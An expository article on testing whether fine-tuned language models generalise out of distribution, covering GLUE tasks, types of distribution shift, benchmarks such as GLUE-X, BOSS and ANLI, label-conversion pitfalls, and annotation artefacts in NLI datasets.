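# Testing whether fine-tuned language models generalise out of distribution: what GLUE-style test splits can and cannot establish

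## What does it mean to test a fine-tuned model in and out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution testing checks whether a language model that learned a task from one collection of examples can still do the task on examples from somewhere else. Researchers take a model pretrained on a large amount of text, fine-tune it on labelled examples of a single task, and score it on two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) test set contains held-out examples from the same source as the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has the same task, but its text differs in source, style, topic or construction. For example, if a sentiment classifier was trained on one-sentence film reviews by critics, the OOD test set might contain full-length reviews by ordinary viewers.

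Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, describe testing on out-of-distribution (OOD) data as the most popular way to evaluate generalisation in language models, so popular that researchers often treat "OOD performance" and "generalisation" as the same thing. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, describe modern language models as brittle on data that differ from their training data.

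### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Much of the work on this subject follows a method that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google made standard with their model *BERT* (2018). They first pretrained the model on a corpus of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), using two tasks that need no human labels. For the first task, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. For the second, they trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source.

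Fine-tuning comes next, and does need them. BERT turns an input into a list of vectors, one for each word piece and one for a marker at the very start. Call the marker's final vector C and its length H. For a task with K possible labels, the researchers add a single new layer, a K × H matrix W with random initial weights, and compute

softmax(C Wᵀ),

which converts K raw scores into K probabilities. Training then raises the probability of the correct label by adjusting W and all the pretrained weights together. In the smaller BERT, H is 768, so a three-label task adds 2,304 new weights to a model of 110 million. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data for each task and chose the learning rate on a development set, a batch of labelled examples reserved for such choices. The larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted training several times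 with different random settings and kept the run that did best on the development set.

The new layer starts with no knowledge of the task, which hurts when labelled examples are few. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, avoided it by recasting the task as the gap-filling exercise from pretraining. A pattern P rewrites the input x as text with one gap, and a "verbalizer" v assigns a word to each label. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one of their patterns puts "It was", followed by a gap, in front of the review, and the five words are terrible, bad, okay, good and great. If M(w | z) is the score that the model gives to word w in the gap of text z, then the score of label l is

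s(l | x) = M(v(l) | P(x)),

and a softmax over the labels gives probabilities to train on. Their full method also uses the fine-tuned models to label a large pool of unlabelled text for a final classifier. With 100 labelled examples of natural language inference it reached 74.7% accuracy, against 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples the figures were 85.3% and 73.1%.

Patterns also suit models that only predict the next word, since the gap can go at the end. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models to answer "Yes" or "No" after a pair of sentences in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They compared this with in-context learning, which puts the labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The kind of fine-tuning a study uses can affect its OOD results. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Generalisation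 Results Generalise?* that one well-known finding of poor OOD performance after fine-tuning came from models with a new random layer, while later findings of strong performance came from pattern-based fine-tuning, so the results are not directly comparable.

### The GLUE tasks

The usual source of training data is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets. Four of the datasets cover natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, though some of the four use only two labels, entailment and not-entailment. The examples and development-set sizes below come from Hugging Face's GLUE dataset card.

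| Task | Decision | Example → label | Metric | Development examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose." → acceptable | Matthews correlation | 1,043 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | "hide new secretions from the parental units" → negative | Accuracy | 872 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Two wordings of a report that a man accused his brother of distorting evidence → equivalent | Accuracy, F1 | 408 |
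| QQP | Do two Quora questions ask the same thing? | "How is the life of a math student?" / a question about preparing for an exam → not duplicate | Accuracy, F1 | 40,430 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | "A plane is taking off." / "An air plane is taking off." → 5.0 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1,500 |
| MNLI | NLI, three labels, ten kinds of text | "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography." / "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." → neutral | Accuracy | 9,815 matched; 9,832 mismatched |
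| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" / a sentence on the tone of a Digimon series → not entailment | Accuracy | 5,463 |
| RTE | NLI, two labels | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." / "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." → not entailment | Accuracy | 277 |
| WNLI | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole." / "The carrot had a hole." → entailment | Accuracy | 71 |

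Matthews correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and suits tasks where one label is much more common than the other. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The leaderboard ranks systems by macro-average, the unweighted mean of their task scores.

Researchers must upload their predictions to the GLUE website to get an official test score, so for analysis they often use the development set as the ID test set, which Mosbach and colleagues call common practice. Researchers who train on one of these tasks and test on another also need to translate the numeric labels, because 1 stands for "neutral" in MNLI, "not entailment" in RTE and QNLI, and "entailment" in WNLI. If they forget, they will record a sharp drop in accuracy that has nothing to do with generalisation.

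Models soon surpassed the human baseline on GLUE. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave non-expert annotators brief instructions and 20 examples per task, and measured an average human score of 87.1. The best system had averaged 70.0 at the benchmark's launch and 83.9 by late May 2019. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported that the top score had reached 88.4 by early July. They judged GLUE no longer suitable for measuring progress and offered a harder benchmark. Models soon passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3, against 89.8 for humans.

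*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) uses GLUE and SuperGLUE in comparing methods for removing social bias from models, since these methods might damage the models' other abilities. Some OOD benchmarks, such as GLUE-X, also keep the GLUE training sets and add test sets from elsewhere.

### What can change between training and test

Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input text and y is its label. We can treat the process that produced a dataset (the choice of source, the instructions to annotators, any filtering) as drawing pairs from a joint distribution P(x, y). The training set is a sample from P. A held-out set drawn from P is in distribution, and a test set drawn from some other distribution Q is out of distribution.

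This definition is broad. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same general definition in a different branch of machine learning, notes that the label OOD does not by itself specify what changed. According to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), the definition of OOD data can be less clear-cut for language than elsewhere, partly because a natural distribution over language is hard to specify. Nobody can write down P for film reviews, for example, so in practice researchers have two sets of texts and an account of where each came from.

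The joint distribution factorises in two equivalent ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the factors to separate the main types of shift.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change, so P(x) differs from Q(x), but the rule P(y | x) that links inputs to labels stays fixed. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained sentiment models on the short expert reviews of SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, a set of full-length reviews by amateurs. Praise counts as positive in both datasets, but length and vocabulary differ. GLUE includes a similar case in MNLI, an NLI dataset with a "matched" section from the same genres as its training data and a "mismatched" section from other genres. The larger BERT scored 86.7% on the matched section and 85.9% on the mismatched section.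 *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) observes that OOD research commonly assumes covariate shift.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each label occurs, P(y), while the inputs that go with each label, P(x | y), keep the same character. A sentiment model trained on equal numbers of good and bad reviews meets label shift if it moves to a site where nine reviews in ten are good. Changes in label frequency occur inside GLUE too. The WNLI training set is balanced, but 65% of its test set is "not entailment", so a system that gives that answer every time scores 65% on the test set and about 50% on the training set without having learned anything. Many teams did submit exactly such predictions, as the SuperGLUE paper records. (WNLI is not a pure case, since the test examples also come from a new source, fiction books.)

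In concept shift, the rule P(y | x) changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. In NLI, concept shift could occur if one team of annotators were told to accept whatever a reasonable reader would infer and another to accept only what strictly follows. The same pair of sentences could then have different labels in the two datasets, and no model could match both.

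Terminology varies between papers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, uses "label shift" for a change in P(y | x), which most of the works above would call concept shift.

### What held-out accuracy estimates

Let f be the fine-tuned model and acc(f, P) the probability that f(x) = y for a new pair (x, y) drawn from the distribution P. The share of correct answers on m held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of acc(f, P) if the examples are independent draws from P and nobody used them to train or select f. The standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m), where a = acc(f, P). At 80% accuracy, this is 0.4 percentage points on MNLI's matched development set and 2.4 points on RTE's.

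The conditions can fail even within a benchmark. In WNLI, some hypotheses appear in both the training and development sets with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training set gets those development examples wrong. The CoLA test score combines results from an in-domain and an out-of-domain section.

Even a perfect estimate of acc(f, P) leaves acc(f, Q) open. Take covariate shift, the mildest case in one respect, since the right answers do not change. If a(x) is the probability that f labels input x correctly, then

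acc(f, P) = Σ P(x) a(x) and acc(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) a(x).

The two sums weight the same strengths and weaknesses differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the reviews in P are sarcastic, and that a model gets 96% of plain reviews and 40% of sarcastic ones right. Its ID accuracy is 93.2%, but on a site where 60% of reviews are sarcastic, its accuracy is 62.4%. The ID test cannot distinguish this model from one that gets 93.2% of both kinds right, which would also score 93.2% on the new site.

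If the ratio Q(x)/P(x) were known, one could estimate acc(f, Q) by reweighting the held-out examples. But the ratio is rarely known for text, and the method fails for inputs that never occur under P. It also assumes that the labelling rule is the same under P and Q. Lin and colleagues split distribution shifts in language models into observable and unobservable parts, and argue that the established adjustments deal only with the observable part. The direct solution is to collect labelled examples from Q, which make up an OOD test set.

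Hupkes and colleagues describe how, for decades, researchers typically split a single dataset at random and measured generalisation by the score on the held-out part. This continued until a series of studies found models that scored very well on such splits but failed on other data.

### Four claims that an OOD score might support

Suppose a model trained on SST-2 does well on IMDb. Authors draw conclusions of very different reach from results like this.

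The most modest claim is that the model scores well on this OOD set, meaning acc(f, Q) is high for one particular Q. Supporting it requires a sample from Q that has reliable labels, is large enough for the precision claimed, and has not leaked into the training data.

A stronger claim is that the model handles this kind of shift, for example the move from short professional reviews to long amateur ones. Hupkes and colleagues call the motive behind such work practical, because people want to know where they can deploy a model. The stronger claim covers many distributions, including IMDb, so the evidence has to include several test sets that share the shift but differ in other ways. Boglioni and colleagues find that most studies use a single out-of-distribution test set per task.

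Some go further and conclude that the model has learned the task. According to Boglioni and colleagues, authors typically assume after a high OOD score that the model has found a good solution and does not rely on spurious features. In what Hupkes and colleagues call "intrinsic" studies, researchers treat failure as proof that the model never learned the task as intended. Both conclusions are about the rule that produces the model's answers. A different rule might give the same answers as the intended one on every test set used so far, so the evidence must include cases where the intended rule and plausible alternatives give different answers.

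The last claim is that method A generalises better than method B. This claim is broader than the others because it is about a training procedure, and each run of a procedure produces a different model. Supporting it requires repeated runs of both methods under matched conditions, on more than one dataset if the claim is meant to be general. Mosbach and colleagues point out that most earlier studies that found better OOD generalisation from in-context learning than from fine-tuning had used much larger models for in-context learning. For example, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was compared with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. A difference in their scores could come from the method or from the size of the model.

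## How are out-of-distribution test sets for GLUE tasks built?

Researchers build OOD test sets by using another dataset for the same task, holding out one genre or time period of a dataset, or writing new examples that target a suspected weakness. Hupkes and colleagues sort such methods by how much the experimenter controls. An experimenter who uses two existing corpora controls neither the texts nor how they are divided. One who splits a corpus by an artificial criterion, such as sentence length, controls only the division. Generating the test examples gives the experimenter much more control over what changes between training and test data.

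We can write any of these as a rule applied to a property τ of each example. If B is the distribution of all the data in an experiment, then

P(x, y) = B(x, y | f_train(τ) = true) and Q(x, y) = B(x, y | f_test(τ) = true).

For a genre split, τ is the genre, and f_train might select telephone conversations while f_test selects letters. The formula includes only one property, but real texts that differ in genre also differ in length, vocabulary, date and authorship.

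### Other datasets, genres and periods

Hendrycks and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind from seven datasets. They paired SST-2 with IMDb, training on each and testing on the other. They split most of the other datasets by metadata: restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, MNLI by genre, and the similarity task STS-B by the source of its sentences. The table gives some of their results for the smaller BERT.

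| Task | Training data → OOD test data | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| Sentiment | IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Sentiment | American → Japanese restaurants | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| NLI | Telephone → letters | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| NLI | Telephone → face-to-face conversation | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Similarity | Image captions → video captions | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| Similarity | News headlines → news sentences (MSRpar) | 87.0 | 69.9 |

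The similarity scores are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies. The largest drop in the table, 17.1 points, is between two news sources, while moving from telephone calls to letters did not lower the score. Genre labels are therefore a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main finding was that pretrained models' scores fell less than those of older models. When the test data changed from image captions to video captions, the score of an LSTM, a type of network common before BERT, fell from 75.7 to 38.3. The score of RoBERTa, a BERT-like model with more pretraining data, went from 94.2 to 94.3. Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops, but RoBERTa generalised better than the larger BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to more diverse pretraining data.

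A test set can also come from the same source as the training data but from a later period. Topics and vocabulary change in the meantime, much as they do for a deployed system. Building such a test set requires dated examples, and Hupkes and colleagues found studies of this kind for only a limited range of tasks, including sentiment analysis. Neither GLUE-X nor BOSS, the two benchmarks examined below, has such a test.

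Sometimes nobody has checked that the test data differ from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues call this "assumed shift" and report that its share of the literature grew in the years before their review. They suspect the cause is the use of huge, often private training corpora, which outsiders cannot compare with the test set.

### Background features and semantic features

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, offer a way to describe what changes. They split the representation φ(x) of an input into semantic features φₛ(x), which carry information about the label, and background features φ_b(x), which do not:

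P(φ_b(x) | y) = P(φ_b(x)), but P(φₛ(x) | y) ≠ P(φₛ(x)).

In a background shift, the changes are mainly in background features, which are not tied to the label. When a sentiment model trained on film reviews is tested on book reviews, "book" replaces "movie", but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. In a semantic shift, the features tied to the label change, most clearly when new classes appear, as when a flight-booking system might receive a request for meal vouchers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses nearly the same division, with covariate shift in place of background shift.

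Arora and colleagues studied which methods can detect unfamiliar inputs, and new classes are good test cases for that. New classes are less useful for measuring accuracy, because a classifier with no output for "meal voucher" will get every example of that class wrong. OOD versions of GLUE tasks therefore mostly keep the classes and change the background.

The division is harder to apply to HANS, a challenge set of NLI pairs made from templates, in which the two sentences share most of their words. Arora and colleagues class it as a background shift because its templates are unusual, but they also call word overlap a "spurious" semantic feature, meaning that it helps predict the label in the training set but not in general. A dataset artefact like this is not background, because it is related to the label in training, but it is not part of the task either. Many challenge sets target such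 artefacts.

### Challenge sets

Paraphrase datasets such as QQP contain few pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* to supply such pairs, for example "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". *ParaFusion* (2024) describes the construction in two steps. A language model first swaps words within a sentence while keeping it natural. Back translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, then produces true paraphrases with similar words in a different order. Without the second step, most high-overlap pairs would be non-paraphrases, and a model could learn to treat high overlap as a sign of different meaning. Human raters judged each sentence's fluency and whether each pair was a paraphrase.

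PAWS contains 108,463 pairs, some built from QQP questions and some from Wikipedia. The QQP part keeps the same source of text but changes how word overlap relates to the label, so it isolates one suspected weakness, reliance on word overlap, much better than a new domain could. Models trained on existing datasets scored below 40%, worse than random guessing. Adding PAWS examples to their training data raised their scores to 85%.

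In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) let annotators choose which of a model's weaknesses to target. Each writer received a passage and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the label of each hypothesis that fooled the model. If two of them agreed with the writer, the label was kept, and if they split, a third decided.

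One passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer intended to contradict it with the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered "entailment", but two of three checkers agreed with the writer.

Nie and colleagues collected the examples in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The first round used BERT-large, trained on MNLI and SNLI, an NLI dataset whose premises are image captions. The second and third rounds used groups of RoBERTa models trained on more data, including examples from earlier rounds. The first two test sets, A1 and A2, have 1,000 examples each, and A3 has 1,200. Every test example is a verified model error, and the three labels are balanced.

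This filter makes the scores depend heavily on the opponent. In the first round, only 18.33% of the collected examples were verified errors, and the test set comes entirely from these. BERT was the opponent for A1, so it scored 0.0% by design, while RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6%. On A2 and A3, where the opponents were RoBERTa models, BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8% and RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1%, even though RoBERTa did better on MNLI (90.8% to 86.7%). The filter puts models that resemble the opponent at a disadvantage. A low ANLI score reflects real errors, since people checked the labels, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would fail on ordinary text.

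An easier method is to edit existing examples. Arora and colleagues use a stress test for MNLI that appends "and true is true" to every hypothesis, or misspells a word in the premise. Neither edit should change the correct label, so a good model should ignore it. They also use IMDb film reviews that annotators changed as little as possible to reverse the sentiment, where a good model has to notice the change.

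### Making the labels match

Datasets for the same task often have different labels. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) lists three classes for MNLI and SNLI, but two for RTE, QNLI, HANS and the NLI dataset SciTail. Someone who trains on MNLI and tests on RTE has to convert one set of labels into the other, and how they do this affects the score.

The usual conversion merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". Suppose the three original labels are equally common. Before the merger, a system that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. Afterwards, one that always answers "not entailment" scores 66.7%. A system that guesses at random among the original three labels rises from 33.3% to

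(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 55.6%.

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label also hides errors. A model that recognises entailment perfectly but guesses between the other two labels would score 100% instead of 66.7%.

This matters for the NLI results of Arora and colleagues, who merge the labels whenever RTE is on one side of the comparison. Their model trained on RTE scored 75.1% on RTE itself, 77.3% on MNLI and 82.0% on SNLI, so it seems to do better away from home. But always answering "not entailment" would score about 67% on the merged versions of MNLI and SNLI, against roughly 50% on RTE. A fairer comparison is how far the model gets from that baseline b towards a perfect score:

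(accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

The model covers about 50% of the distance on RTE, 32% on MNLI and 46% on SNLI, and the apparent gains disappear. In the other direction, a model trained on SNLI scored 90.1% on SNLI but 67.5% on RTE. The 90.1% appears to be a three-label accuracy, since the same number is also used in the comparison with MNLI, while the 67.5% is a two-label accuracy. The 22.6-point difference therefore reflects a change of task as well as a change of data.

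Deleting a class instead of merging it has other side effects. If researchers remove all neutral examples from a sentiment test set, the accuracy expected from random guessing rises from one third to one half, and the unclear cases disappear. They must also decide how to score a three-label model that still predicts "neutral". Suppose it gives a mildly positive review probabilities of 0.45 for neutral, 0.30 for positive and 0.25 for negative. Its prediction is wrong if "neutral" is still a permitted answer, but right if the researchers compare only the positive and negative probabilities.

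Discarding examples can make a task easier even when the number of classes stays at three. To build BOSS, Yuan and Chen's team labelled one-star Amazon and Yelp reviews negative, three-star reviews neutral and five-star reviews positive, and discarded those with two or four stars. A model is therefore never tested on the reviews that fall between two classes.

### GLUE-X

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined several of these constructions in one benchmark covering the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. They used only ID data to choose each model's settings and checkpoint, then tested the model on the OOD sets without further training. The scores in the table are for ELECTRA-large, the best of the 19 models they fine-tuned.

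| GLUE training set | OOD test sets (number of examples) | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb (50,000), Yelp (598,000), Amazon (4,000,000), Flipkart (205,041) | 97.25 | 94.67 |
| CoLA | Grammar Test (304,277) | 74.33 | 37.85 |
| STS-B | SICK (9,840) | 88.06 | 81.14 |
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) | 89.29 | 76.94 |
| QNLI | NewsQA, converted (119,525) | 93.65 | 80.44 |
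| RTE | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) | 88.45 | 78.74 |
| MRPC | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) | 92.60 | 69.96 |
| QQP | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) | 89.84 | 77.24 |
| Macro-average | | 89.18 | 74.62 |

Yang and colleagues report 15 OOD datasets. Their list has 16 pairings but 14 distinct names, because SICK and Twitter each appear twice.

The headline result is a decay of 20.05%. For each model, they took the macro-averages and computed

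(ID − OOD) / ID,

then averaged over the 19 models. This is a relative figure, which readers could easily mistake for percentage points. Across the same models, the average score went from 84.0 to 67.2, a fall of 16.8 points. ELECTRA-large had the smallest decay, 16.33%, and the smallest GPT-2 had the largest, 22.88%.

The losses behind this average vary widely between tasks. ELECTRA-large lost 2.6 points on sentiment and 36.5 on CoLA, and the CoLA loss accounts for nearly a third of its total. Without CoLA, its decay would be 12.5%. CoLA is also scored by Matthews correlation, so a point on it is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

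The CoLA result depends on the Grammar Test, which Yang and colleagues made from multiple-choice questions in high-school English exams. They filled each gap with the correct answer to make an acceptable example and with a wrong answer to make an unacceptable one, such as "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." But in many exams, a wrong option can be grammatical and fail only on meaning. If the Grammar Test has many such items, both the sentences and the rule for labelling them differ from CoLA's, and a model that had learned grammaticality perfectly would still lose points.

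GLUE-X counts as OOD both a test set that barely differs from the original and one built to target a particular shortcut. MNLI's OOD score includes the mismatched section, on which BERT scored within a point of its result on the matched section. Yuan and Chen's team left the mismatched section out of BOSS because they considered the two too similar. ELECTRA-large's OOD average for MNLI is 76.94% in the table. If the three OOD sets count equally and the model did as well on the mismatched section as on the matched one, its average on the other two, SNLI and SICK, would be 70.8%. RTE's OOD score includes HANS, whose sentences were generated from templates to target one shortcut, although Yang and colleagues distinguish GLUE-X from work on challenge datasets and describe its data as genuine.

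MRPC and QQP serve as each other's out-of-distribution test sets because both are about paraphrase. But people might set different thresholds for "the same" when judging MRPC's news sentences and QQP's questions, which would be a concept shift. A model trained on MRPC could then lose points on QQP by applying the standard it had correctly learned. ELECTRA-large lost 22.6 points when trained on MRPC and tested on QQP, and 12.6 points when trained on QQP and tested on MRPC.

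For STS-B, Yang and colleagues rounded SICK's similarity scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4, to fit the classification format of the other tasks. Scores of 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3, while 3.6 becomes 4. Rounding therefore removes some of the distinctions that STS-B trains a model to make, and enlarges some differences too small to matter.

The individual comparisons are still useful, since IMDb and Yelp are reasonable tests of a sentiment model and all 19 models were tested on the same data. But the 20.05% figure is specific to this set of dataset pairings, and another reasonable set could produce a much larger or smaller number.

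### BOSS and the choice of hard test sets

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier researchers had chosen OOD datasets by habit and popularity, leaving some dataset pairs too alike and some tests too easy. They proposed a protocol for choosing datasets and used it to build BOSS, which covers five tasks with one in-distribution and three OOD datasets each. Under the protocol, the training set should be large and diverse, and the OOD sets should come from different sources and differ from the training set in meaning. Among the remaining candidates, the researchers prefer those on which a trained model's performance drops most.

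For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues started with seven datasets. IMDb and DSC, a set of product reviews, could not serve as training data because they have no neutral class. SemEval, made of tweets, and SST, the three-label counterpart of SST-2, were too small. They chose Amazon over Yelp for training because Amazon's reviews cover 29 product categories.

They next measured similarity with SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector. They averaged the vectors of all the texts in a dataset to get a centre c, and compared datasets A and B by the cosine of the angle between their centres:

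similarity(A, B) = 100 × (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖).

IMDb and SST, which researchers often use as an ID–OOD pair, scored 84.62. Only two of the other 20 pairs scored higher. Finally, T5-large, a pretrained model, was trained on Amazon and tested on all the datasets. It scored 90.94% on Amazon's own test set.

| Candidate | Source | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of Amazon-trained model | In BOSS? |
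|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 | No |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 | Yes |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 | No |
| SST | Film reviews | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 | Yes |

The protocol allows one dataset per source. It includes DynaSent, the only adversarial candidate, and SemEval, the only Twitter candidate, both of which had low similarity to Amazon and caused large performance drops. For film reviews, it uses SST rather than IMDb because SST was less similar to Amazon and caused a larger drop.

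Similarity predicted difficulty poorly. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp or IMDb is, yet accuracy on it was more than 40 points lower. This makes sense because an average vector mostly captures the texts' topics and contains no information about their labels. People wrote some of DynaSent's sentences to fool a model, much as in ANLI.

Yuan and colleagues also made exceptions to the similarity rule. For NLI, with MNLI as the training set, they excluded SNLI, which had a similarity of 47.42, but kept WANLI, which had 85.23. They reasoned that some resemblance was natural because WANLI derives from MNLI. The trained model scored 87.32% on SNLI and 63.32% on WANLI, compared with 89.40% on MNLI. They then excluded BioNLI and DocNLI because accuracy fell too little, to 77.63% and 75.67%. Both datasets have only two classes, which could partly explain why they seemed easy.

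Models take longer to reach scores near 100% on a benchmark of hard cases, so differences between them stay visible for longer. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, still found no unified benchmark for robustness. An explicit protocol for building a test set at least lets others see and dispute each choice.

But the selection changes what an average drop means, because the three sentiment sets in BOSS are the candidates on which the Amazon-trained model did worst. Its mean accuracy on them was 57.5%, a drop of 33.5 points from its ID score. Over all six candidates the mean was 75.0%, a drop of 15.9 points, and on the three rejected sets it was 92.5%, which is no drop. Two of the six, IMDb and DSC, have only two classes, which raises the model's accuracy somewhat. Without them, the mean over the remaining four is 65.4%, still well above the mean for the chosen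 three.

Yuan and colleagues looked for large drops and kept them, so the 33.5 points don't show how far a sentiment model's score usually falls on new text. The 15.9 points don't show this either, because the six candidates are just the datasets that happened to exist and pass the first filter. To estimate a typical drop, researchers would have to decide which settings they care about and sample test sets from those settings before seeing any model's score.

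## Can a model score well without doing the task?

On the NLI dataset SNLI, a model that sees only the hypothesis can pick the right label for about two-thirds of the examples. Without the premise, it cannot judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Instead it uses dataset artefacts, patterns that the people who wrote the examples left by accident. A model given both sentences could use the same patterns and still do well on an in-distribution test set, because its examples contain them too.

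### How crowdworkers leave artefacts

To build SNLI, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). MNLI used the same procedure with other kinds of text. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers adopted habits that let them write quickly. For entailment, they often replaced details in the caption with more general terms, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. For neutral hypotheses, they added a cause or purpose that the caption did not mention. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or described someone as asleep. Cats are common in SNLI's contradictions, probably because so many captions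 are about dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. SNLI's guidelines gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with hypotheses about animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets on a couch. Gururangan's team measured how strongly each word is associated with each label by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ],

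which is zero when the two are unrelated. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the top five words for entailment.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise. Of all entailed hypotheses, 8.8% consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

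### Hypothesis-only baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of each example, usually the hypothesis in NLI. If the hypotheses contained no information about the labels, such a model could do no better than always giving the most common label.

Gururangan's team used fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on the matched section of MNLI and 52.3% on the mismatched section. Always guessing the most common label would score 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets, and it beat that baseline on six of them. The table shows some of their results.

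| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | Written by workers | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Converted automatically from another task | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Converted from science exam answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Existing sentences edited by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
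| DPR | Converted from a pronoun task | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The largest gain was on SNLI. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result, 80.6%, for models that saw both sentences. Poliak and colleagues point out that some gains might come from knowledge of the world rather than from artefacts. Such knowledge could help with a SciTail hypothesis such as "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes".

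These results predate BERT, but later models can still use the cues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, fine-tuned the small version of ELECTRA on SNLI. The model scored 61.6% when given only the hypothesis and 89.4% when given both sentences, while chance is 33.3%. In the training set, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions.

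Román Jaimes argues that 61.6% should replace 33.3% as the baseline for SNLI, and that any score between the two probably comes from artefacts. The higher baseline is sensible, since a model can reach 61.6% without comparing the sentences. But the claim about artefacts doesn't follow for every model, because one that ignored all the cues and judged every pair on its meaning, but not very accurately, could also score 55%.

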